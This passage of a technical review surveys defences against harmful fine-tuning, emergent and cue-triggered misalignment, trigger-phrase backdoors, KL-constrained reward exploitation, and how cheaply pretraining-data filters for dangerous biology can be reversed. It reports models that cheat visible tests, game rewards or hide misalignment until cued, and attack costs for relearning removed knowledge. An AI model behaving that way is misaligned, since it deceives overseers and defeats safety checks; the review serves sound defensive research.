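L_task is the loss on the customer's examples. The reference is normally the safe model as it was before fine-tuning, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the trained model gives a possible next word w the probability q(w) and the reference gives it p(w), then

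KL = Σ q(w) · ln( q(w) / p(w) )

summed over all possible next words. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. It grows quickly when the trained model favours words that the reference almost never uses.

A simplified case shows how the penalty works. Suppose that a model can either comply with a harmful request or refuse it, that the reference complies 1% of the time, and that the training examples always comply. If q is the trained model's rate of compliance, the loss is

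−ln q + λ · [ q · ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.99) ]

Training settles where the slope is zero, which happens when

ln( q/(1 − q) ) + 4.6 = 1/(λq)

With λ = 0.1, compliance settles near 99.6%, so the anchor does almost nothing. With λ = 1 it settles near 28%, and with λ = 10 near 6%. (These values of λ don't carry over to real models, which make a choice like this at every word.)

Suppose the customer wants to teach the model a harmless new notation, and the reference model answers correctly in it 1% of the time. The same equation applies, so with a λ of 10 the tuned model would answer correctly 6% of the time. The formula measures only how far the model has moved from the reference, so it penalizes a useful change as much as a harmful one.

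KL anchors add little computing overhead. With LoRA, the software can get the reference model's probabilities by switching off the added matrices for one extra pass, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

A related penalty, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space), acts on the activations:

L = L_task + λ · ‖x − x₀‖²

Here x is a list of the trained model's activations, and x₀ is the same list for the original model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used activations from only every fifth layer to save memory. LDIFS is meant to preserve the concepts a model has learned, even where fine-tuning changes its answers.

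### Anchoring the first few words

A constraint on fine-tuning doesn't have to be equally strong for every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" when given 96.1% of the harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. When the researchers started the answers of Llama-2-7B, the version without safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

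Harmful fine-tuning affects the first few tokens of a model's answers most. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on 100 harmful examples, these tokens had the largest gradients and their probabilities shifted most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

They therefore designed a loss that holds the opening of an answer in place and leaves the rest fairly free:

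Σ (2/β_t) · log(1 + r_t^(−β_t))

The sum runs over the tokens of the wanted answer. For token number t, r_t is the probability the trained model gives it, divided by the probability the reference gave it. This is the NPO loss from unlearning turned around. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it multiplies the push from each token by

2/(1 + r_t^β_t)

which is 1 at the start and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was in the reference. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token's probability has grown tenfold, the push falls to 2% of normal if β is 2, but only to 89% if β is 0.1.

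This limit affects harmful answers much more than ordinary ones. If the reference model gives "Sure" a one-in-a-million chance in reply to a harmful request, a tenfold increase still leaves that chance negligible. The limit hardly matters for a token with a 50% chance, because its probability can at most double.

The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat were good:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, anchored | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, anchored |
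|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The anchor meaningfully reduced the model's gains from fine-tuning only in mathematics, by about a quarter. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the other model in the study, had no such reduction in mathematics.

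Anchoring a fine-tuned model to a reference model preserves the reference model's safety training, including its weaknesses. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama chat model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. They reduced this to 2.8% by training the model to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. This training also reduced the accidental damage to safety from harmless fine-tuning, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

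*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to constrain based on what they are rather than where they appear in the answer. It compares a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions and picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most.

### Antibody and Surgery

Two defences from 2026 aim more directly at the harmful examples in a customer's data. In ordinary training, every example in a batch has an equal say in the next change to the weights. Nguyen and colleagues' method, Antibody, gives each example i its own weight w_i:

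new θ = θ − η · Σ w_i · ∇ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on that example. Antibody uses the model's existing safety training to estimate which examples are harmful and gives those less weight. The host first moves the model to a flat region of the harmful loss, and the weighting is meant to keep limiting the effect of harmful examples as the run continues.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, penalize a pattern in the model's attention heads, the components that set how much each token draws on the others. Heads often give a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, whatever it means. Researchers call this token an attention sink. For each head h, let d_h be the attention going to the sink when a harmful question has a harmful answer, minus the attention going there when it has a refusal. The loss is

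L = L_task + λ · average over heads of max(0, d_h)

so training discourages heads from attending to the sink more on harmful answers than on refusals.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on models with 8 to 14 billion weights, Surgery's harmful scores were on average 5.5% to 11.4% lower than those of six rival methods, with similar accuracy on the customer's task. They were 9.4% lower than those of Qi and colleagues' first-token anchor. But the explanation for why Surgery works is poorly supported. In one test, raising the share of harmful data from zero to a half increased the number of heads with a positive d_h only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself about whether switching off those heads makes the model more or less harmful.

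Hosts may need more than one defence. Li and colleagues tested defences under the same conditions and found that one applied before, during or after fine-tuning rarely works against attacks made at another stage.

### Emergent misalignment

All of the methods above aim to preserve refusals. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusals. A model with weak refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, whereas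 an emergently misaligned model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. The model may forget its safety training, or fine-tuning may strengthen a direction in the activations that corresponds to a malicious character. Kaczér and colleagues also describe *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that a model needs a smaller change to its weights to misbehave in general than to misbehave on only one task, and that the general solution is more stable. If so, training will tend to produce the general solution unless something prevents it.

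### Supplying the bad behaviour during training

The simplest way to constrain a fine-tuning run is to mix safe examples with the customer's data. The total loss is then the task loss plus the ordinary next-word loss on the safe examples, so a general shift towards bad behaviour lowers the task loss but raises the loss on the safe examples. Two less obvious methods supply the bad behaviour from outside, so that the model doesn't have to learn it.

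Preventive steering does this through the activations. The developer has the model answer a set of questions twice, once under instructions to be evil and once under instructions to be helpful. The average difference between the activations is the persona vector, e. During fine-tuning, the software adds it to the activations h in one layer:

h + α·e

where α sets the strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model then no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. After training, the developer removes the vector. The weights have learned the task with the malice supplied from outside, so they should contain less of it themselves.

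Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the training prompts. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to each one and leaves the answers unchanged. The model can then learn to misbehave only when asked, and ordinary users don't ask. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* on coding problems whose sample solutions cheated by working only for the visible test. During training, they told the model that its code should pass the given test and fail on everything else. With two of their four prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before it, even though every training example was a cheat.

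The method also reduced flattery of users who were wrong, rudeness in online arguments and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Prompts that more reliably produced the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations ranging from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases.

But small differences in wording mattered. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well for reducing flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of the six models they checked more willing to misbehave when asked. And a developer has to know what bad behaviour the data will teach before writing the prompt, but a host with thousands of customers often won't know this.

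### Comparing the methods

Kaczér and colleagues compared these methods on two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used four datasets: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. Each contained 6,000 subtly harmful answers to innocent questions, of which 5,400 went into training. They then asked each model 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish didn't count.

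Safe examples came from WildGuardMix, a public collection of instructions and answers, and made up an extra 5% of the data. The researchers first picked them at random and then tried choosing the most useful ones. For each candidate, let A be the safe model's average loss per token on the answer, and M the average loss of several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. They ranked candidates by

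(M − A)/(A + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops examples with an unusually low A from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that comes easily to the safe model but not to the misaligned ones. This is a perplexity gap, since perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, because a host wouldn't have a customer's data in advance. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, which tended to make the trained model incoherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

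The table averages results over the four datasets. The last two columns are for the 7B model, and the final one shows how often it gave bad answers on the subject of its training data.

| Method | Misaligned on general questions, 7B | Misaligned on general questions, 32B | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 30.3% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
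| KL anchor | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | not tested | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Safe examples chosen by perplexity gap | 1.0% | 4.5% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL anchor, preventive steering and safe examples all suppressed most of the misalignment. LDIFS had no effect, but this may not have been a fair test of the method. The results barely changed as the researchers raised λ from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty was perhaps too weak throughout that range to constrain anything.

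Kaczér and colleagues consider it an advantage if a method still lets the model learn the bad behaviour in its training data. They reason that a customer may have a legitimate use for a narrow and fairly harmless kind of misbehaviour, and that a constraint should not stop the customer's model from learning its task. Safe examples do best by that standard, but a host might well prefer the KL anchor's result, because safe examples would not make patients much safer. With the chosen safe examples, the 7B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to only 1.5% of the general questions, but to 52% of medical ones.

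The KL anchor doesn't separate the two kinds of learning well. On the medical data, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.1 cut general misalignment from 10.3% to 1.6%, but it also cut bad medical answers from 52.5% to 35.8%. At λ = 0.3, general misalignment was zero, but only 6.6% of medical answers were bad, so the model had learned little from the data.

Choosing the safe examples instead of picking them at random helped less on the larger model. With 5% safe data, 4.5% of the 32B model's general answers were misaligned with chosen examples, compared with 5.2% with random ones. The difference was clearer with an extra 50% of safe data, when the rates were 0.3% and 1.0%. Having the original safe model answer random prompts was another simple option that did well on the 32B model. With 5% of this data, 5.1% of general answers were misaligned, but only 1.8% were incoherent, compared with 7.7% for the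 chosen examples.

All the figures in the table come from single training runs, so small differences may be noise. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured rate of emergent misalignment shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold. When Kaczér and colleagues changed the judge, the scores changed but the methods kept the same ranking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about quick repairs. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

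### What the constraints do to harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the constraints would make it harder for an honest customer to fine-tune a model. The first task was arithmetic with altered symbols. At the first level, for instance, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 makes 8. The second was answering questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. The third was school mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for the third task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with arithmetic averaged over the three levels that alter the symbols.

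| Method | Altered arithmetic | Faroese questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary training | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL anchor | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| LDIFS | 34.0 | 39.5 | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random safe examples | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Safe examples chosen by perplexity gap | 35.7 | 40.3 | not tested |

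With the KL anchor, the model learned nothing about the altered arithmetic. As in the worked example, the reference model assigns a high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so any other answer incurs a large penalty.

More surprisingly, the anchor didn't hurt the Faroese results, even though the model started from zero there too. This is probably because the answers in that test are phrases from a passage the model has just read. The reference probably gives those words a reasonable chance, even if it doesn't produce exactly the right phrase. So a low starting score doesn't show that an anchor will block a task. That depends on how much probability the reference gives to the right answers, which a host could measure before training.

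Preventive steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. With the evil vector added, the model stopped producing correct attempts, so training had nothing to reward. Even with the vector at a fifth of that strength, the model finished training no better than it had started.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding safe examples chosen by perplexity gap is the best option overall. The evidence supports this if the aim is to let customers train on almost anything while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour intact. The method also adds little compute. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs, and the added data makes each run about 5% longer. A host that cares more about coherent answers, and whose customers rarely need to teach the model anything very unusual, might reasonably choose a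 KL anchor instead.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A fine-tuned model can still be misaligned even if it rarely shows it on general questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write their answers as Python text, a format that resembled the code in the training data. For models trained on only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

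The cue can be something a user would mention by chance. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

Mixing in safe data therefore seems to teach the model where to misbehave as well as where not to. Kaczér and colleagues' results fit this pattern: their models with added safe examples did well on general questions and badly on the subject of their training. Training on safe data afterwards worked better in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding cue, which was still about ten times the rate without the cue.

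Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, because the inoculation prompt can itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset of 90 questions whose answers together match Hitler's biography. Each answer is harmless on its own, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, so the dataset also shows why screening uploaded data can fail. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those 90. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without special instructions, but did so nearly every time when given the inoculation prompt. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

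The problem was smaller when the model wrote its own training answers. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written its own training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods may be worth using, since they usually make misalignment rarer even when a cue is present. But a host needs to test the model with prompts that resemble the customer's data, because the standard questions can make it look safe.

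Misalignment can also return after the constraint ends. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that a little further training without the penalty made the bad behaviour spread. We would expect this if general misalignment is the easier solution, because without the penalty, training would move the model away from the narrow one.

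### An anchor is only as good as its reference

A KL anchor may allow more than it seems to, even while it is in force. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies anchors in reinforcement learning, where developers commonly use them to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. The reference model is often one that imitates human text. Such a model must assign some probability to actions that no sensible person would take, because its training data is too limited to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then find and amplify those actions.

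Amplifying them adds surprisingly little to the KL. In the worked example, going from 1% compliance to 100% adds only ln(100), or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Even a limit of 10 nats for a whole conversation lets a model adopt a pattern of behaviour that the reference would produce only once in about 22,000 conversations.

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated this using two copies of Mixtral, an open-weight model, one as a teacher and the other as a student. The more positive the student's lines sounded, the more reward the teacher earned. The researchers capped the KL for each conversation at 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, even to a student who had just said they didn't want to be a bother. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply reliably earned a middling reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and chose the original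 model's teaching as better 89% of the time. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway towards silence, and the judge chose the original 85% of the time.

Most of the KL came from the first few replies. Once the conversation had gone silent, the reference model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. Lengthening the conversations without raising the KL cap didn't make silence less frequent. The average penalty per word can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed completely, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total.

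Refusals seem to be exposed to the same problem. Qi and colleagues found that a safety-trained model differs from its base version mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. A uniform KL anchor would therefore penalize compliance mostly at those tokens and only slightly afterward. This is a good reason to make the anchor strongest at the start of an answer, as they did.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a result about an ideal imitator, which weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the behaviour it has seen. Suppose that something unprecedented happens, and call that event E. From then on, a policy that scores close to the maximum reward is available at a KL cost no greater than a constant times

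K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K(·) is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward, v is the score the policy aims for, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. Because E is unprecedented, the imitator can't rule out that the person it imitates would start pursuing the reward after E. If a short program can describe that possibility, the imitator must give it a fair amount of probability. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data makes the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, but only extremely slowly.

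The experiment shows that a tight limit on KL can permit behaviour that hardly anyone in the reference model's training data would have shown. The teacher's silence was not catastrophic, though. The theorem is about ideal imitators, which real language models are not, and about rewards rather than a customer's examples.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference, which would give each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the trusted person. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability of asking a human for help. If the true model is among those included, anything the trusted person would never do gets a probability of zero, and any finite limit on KL divergence from the reference rules it out. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such a reference.

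An anchor to the references now available can at best preserve the safety a model already has. If the reference contains dangerous knowledge guarded only by shallow refusals, the anchor preserves both. To remove the knowledge, a developer has to change how the reference is made, for instance by filtering its pretraining data.

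## Does filtering the pretraining data give lasting protection?

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the hardest part of unlearning, which is removing knowledge the model has already absorbed. A model that never reads the dangerous text should hold nothing for an attacker to uncover, so the attacker has to teach it the subject. The protection depends on how much dangerous text the filter misses and how much work the teaching takes. The one-weight counterexample of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues shows that the teaching can be quick, since that model held no information about the answer and still learned it in a single step.

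### A keyword list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. The filtering was meant to remove the kind of biology that WMDP-Bio tests. Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material with more science and more question-and-answer examples.

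The filter works in two steps. The first flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list. To make the list, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects, and they kept 6,178. Looking up words takes little compute, and more than 90% of documents pass this step. In the second step, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents classifies the flagged ones. The researchers set a very cautious threshold, removing a document if the model gives it even a 1% chance of being on an unwanted subject.

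They compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skips the second step and removes everything the keyword list catches, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the selected material. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the selected material, where it removed 5.0%. They replaced the removed text with other text, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

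Running both steps on all the text would add 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The larger drawback is that filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter afterwards has to train the model again or resort to unlearning.

### What the filtered models didn't know

WMDP-Bio, which many studies use, is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three large models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used two stricter versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the question, which leaves 868. The other shows the model only the question and checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. The table gives per cent accuracy, and guessing scores 25% on all three versions of WMDP-Bio.

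| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored well above chance on the multiple-choice versions, so either they had still learned some of the material or general biology was enough to answer some of the questions. Scores on general tests hardly changed, although three of the four tests measure common sense and reading rather than science.

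A filtered model might also score badly because its training data contained fewer biology questions in this format. To check, the researchers trained filtered and unfiltered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the stricter multiple-choice version and the gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of it.

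### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the unwanted subjects, including papers that WMDP-Bio's questions came from. Each run went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking.

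The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with circuit breaking. In ten earlier studies that tried to restore this kind of knowledge by fine-tuning, the longest run was 3,000 steps.

The difference was even clearer after harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The unlearning experiments showed that unrelated text can bring back hidden knowledge, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models really lacked most of the knowledge.

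Circuit breaking protected better against some other attacks. When the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, the filtered models answered more questions correctly than the models with circuit breaking. Disturbing the activations also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, though it did little when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect the disturbance taught the models a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

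The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology, but this failed. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to the later stage of training, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. Text that merely sounded like biology may have helped the models guess.

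When the study came out, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes further than the paper, which describes 10,000 steps as not very many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more, and the extra computing costs little.

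### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Filtering the pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models did well. A user could therefore get around the filter by pasting in a paper, and a model with a search tool could find the paper on its own. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the summaries, which is one reason to combine it with filtering.

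The researchers defend filtering by pointing out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. This is a reasonable reply for the simplest cases, but it's weaker if the model can explain a paper that the user doesn't understand or combine findings from several. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do that, because the researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary at hand. The filtered models could find a fact in a passage, which takes much less skill than planning laboratory work from unfamiliar literature.

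### Past 60% in 126 steps

A February 2026 relearning test by Rosati and colleagues seems to contradict the 10,000-step result. They included the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which started at 40.8% on WMDP-Bio. At the highest of their five learning rates, the model passed 60% after 126 steps on average. At the next rate down, it had reached only 47.6% when training stopped at step 510. They give no results for the three lowest rates, where even the unfiltered version doesn't learn effectively.

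The two studies trained the model on very different material. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, with about 33,000 tokens per step. Rosati and colleagues used 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio itself, at six per step, and tested the model on another 255. By step 126 the model had seen about 760 questions, less than one pass through the training set. The model in the second study therefore needed far less text to pass 60% than the difference in steps suggests, but that text closely resembled the test.

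The unfiltered version of this model scored only 52.8% on the full set of questions, so reaching 60% required more than recovering lost knowledge. The same was true of the other models in this test.

We can estimate how much the guessable questions might contribute. Suppose the filtered model learned to answer all 405 of them correctly and stayed at 34.7% on the other 868. Its overall score would be

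(405 + 0.347 × 868) / 1,273 ≈ 55%

The model reached 61.8%, so it probably also learned some biology, or subtler tricks that work on the remaining questions too. Finding out which would require running the same attack on the unfiltered version, and the results table doesn't report that test.

Filtering did better than the earlier defences that Rosati and colleagues tested alongside their own method, SpecDef. At the highest learning rate, none of those earlier defences lasted more than 66 steps on average. At the next rate down, they all failed within about 70 steps, while the filtered model was still below 50% after 510. But the filtered model started from a higher score, so it had fewer points to gain. Part of its advantage may come from the underlying model, which was trained on much less text than Llama and may learn more slowly.

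Both results can therefore be right. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning longer than models with those earlier defences, but the number of steps it can withstand depends heavily on the attacker's data and learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate, between the two highest in the later test. Their figure of 10,000 steps applies to one demanding attack, and other attacks may succeed in fewer.

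### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Some biological models learn from sequences of DNA or protein instead of ordinary text. They can help design medicines, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights, and filtering the training data has been their main safeguard. ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins when training their protein model. Evo 2's developers trained their model on DNA and left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

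There were early signs that these exclusions might not give lasting protection. Scale AI, describing joint work with Princeton University and others, reported that harmful knowledge may persist inside models such as Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

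Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filled this gap in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training both versions themselves. They used the design of ESM-2, an established protein model that learns by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, and trained it at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

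As intended, the filters made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and almost no worse at filling in others. The loss grew with model size, because filtered models improved more slowly on viral proteins than unfiltered ones did. The same happened when the models predicted how mutations would affect proteins, a task the researchers scored by correlation with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

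However, most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. At the largest model size, they accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in filling in sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. The influenza family showed almost no loss in nine sets of measurements. The families differed partly because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more ability to remove there.

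Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed from the pretraining data. At every model size, performance recovered almost completely within 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about 315 billion in pretraining. For the largest model, recovering the ability to fill in viral proteins took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor, which would cost $47 to $79. Recovering predictions about mutations took less than half as much computation. The models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

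Fine-tuning a filtered model on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, restored part of its lost ability to make predictions for viral proteins. It closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned. The unfiltered model gained more from the same data, so the filtered model remained worse after both were fine-tuned.

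These experiments measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the risk of harm. The researchers also trained each model only once. But their result on cost is hard to dismiss, because they made a direct comparison with unfiltered models of the same size, and cheaper attacks than theirs may exist.

### What it costs to reverse a filter

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of reversing *Deep Ignorance*'s filter. They treat the 10,000 steps as the training needed to recover the lost performance. Four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, so they estimate that one full run takes close to 10 processor-hours. At $5 per processor-hour, that comes to about $50, and they conclude that reversal would cost less than $100.

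A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is slightly less than the 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations that restored the largest protein model's ability to fill in viral proteins. Training the filtered language model took about 15,600 processor-hours. Reversing the filter therefore takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to build the model, so filtering falls far short of forcing an attacker to start from scratch.

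The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, and getting that data may be the bigger obstacle. The developers of the WMDP tests spent over $200,000 on their questions and datasets. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Data on truly dangerous subjects might be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers used in research. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text their filter had removed.

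How much protection filtering gives depends on the subject. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so for protein models the attacker needs little more than the $80 of computing. For practical laboratory knowledge that few people have written down, getting the data could be the main obstacle, but a filter also makes little difference because so little of that knowledge would be in the training data anyway. The case for filtering is strongest for subjects in between, where there is enough text to teach a model during pretraining but finding and sorting it again takes expertise.

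### Filtering single words, and larger models

A document filter must keep or remove each document whole, so it can keep a travel article that contains a sentence about viruses and remove a long biology textbook because of one chapter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. As an early sign of why this matters, they mention that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

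Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of their models while preserving biology and other subjects. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared them by compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C′

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C′ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, replacing the tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match it on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

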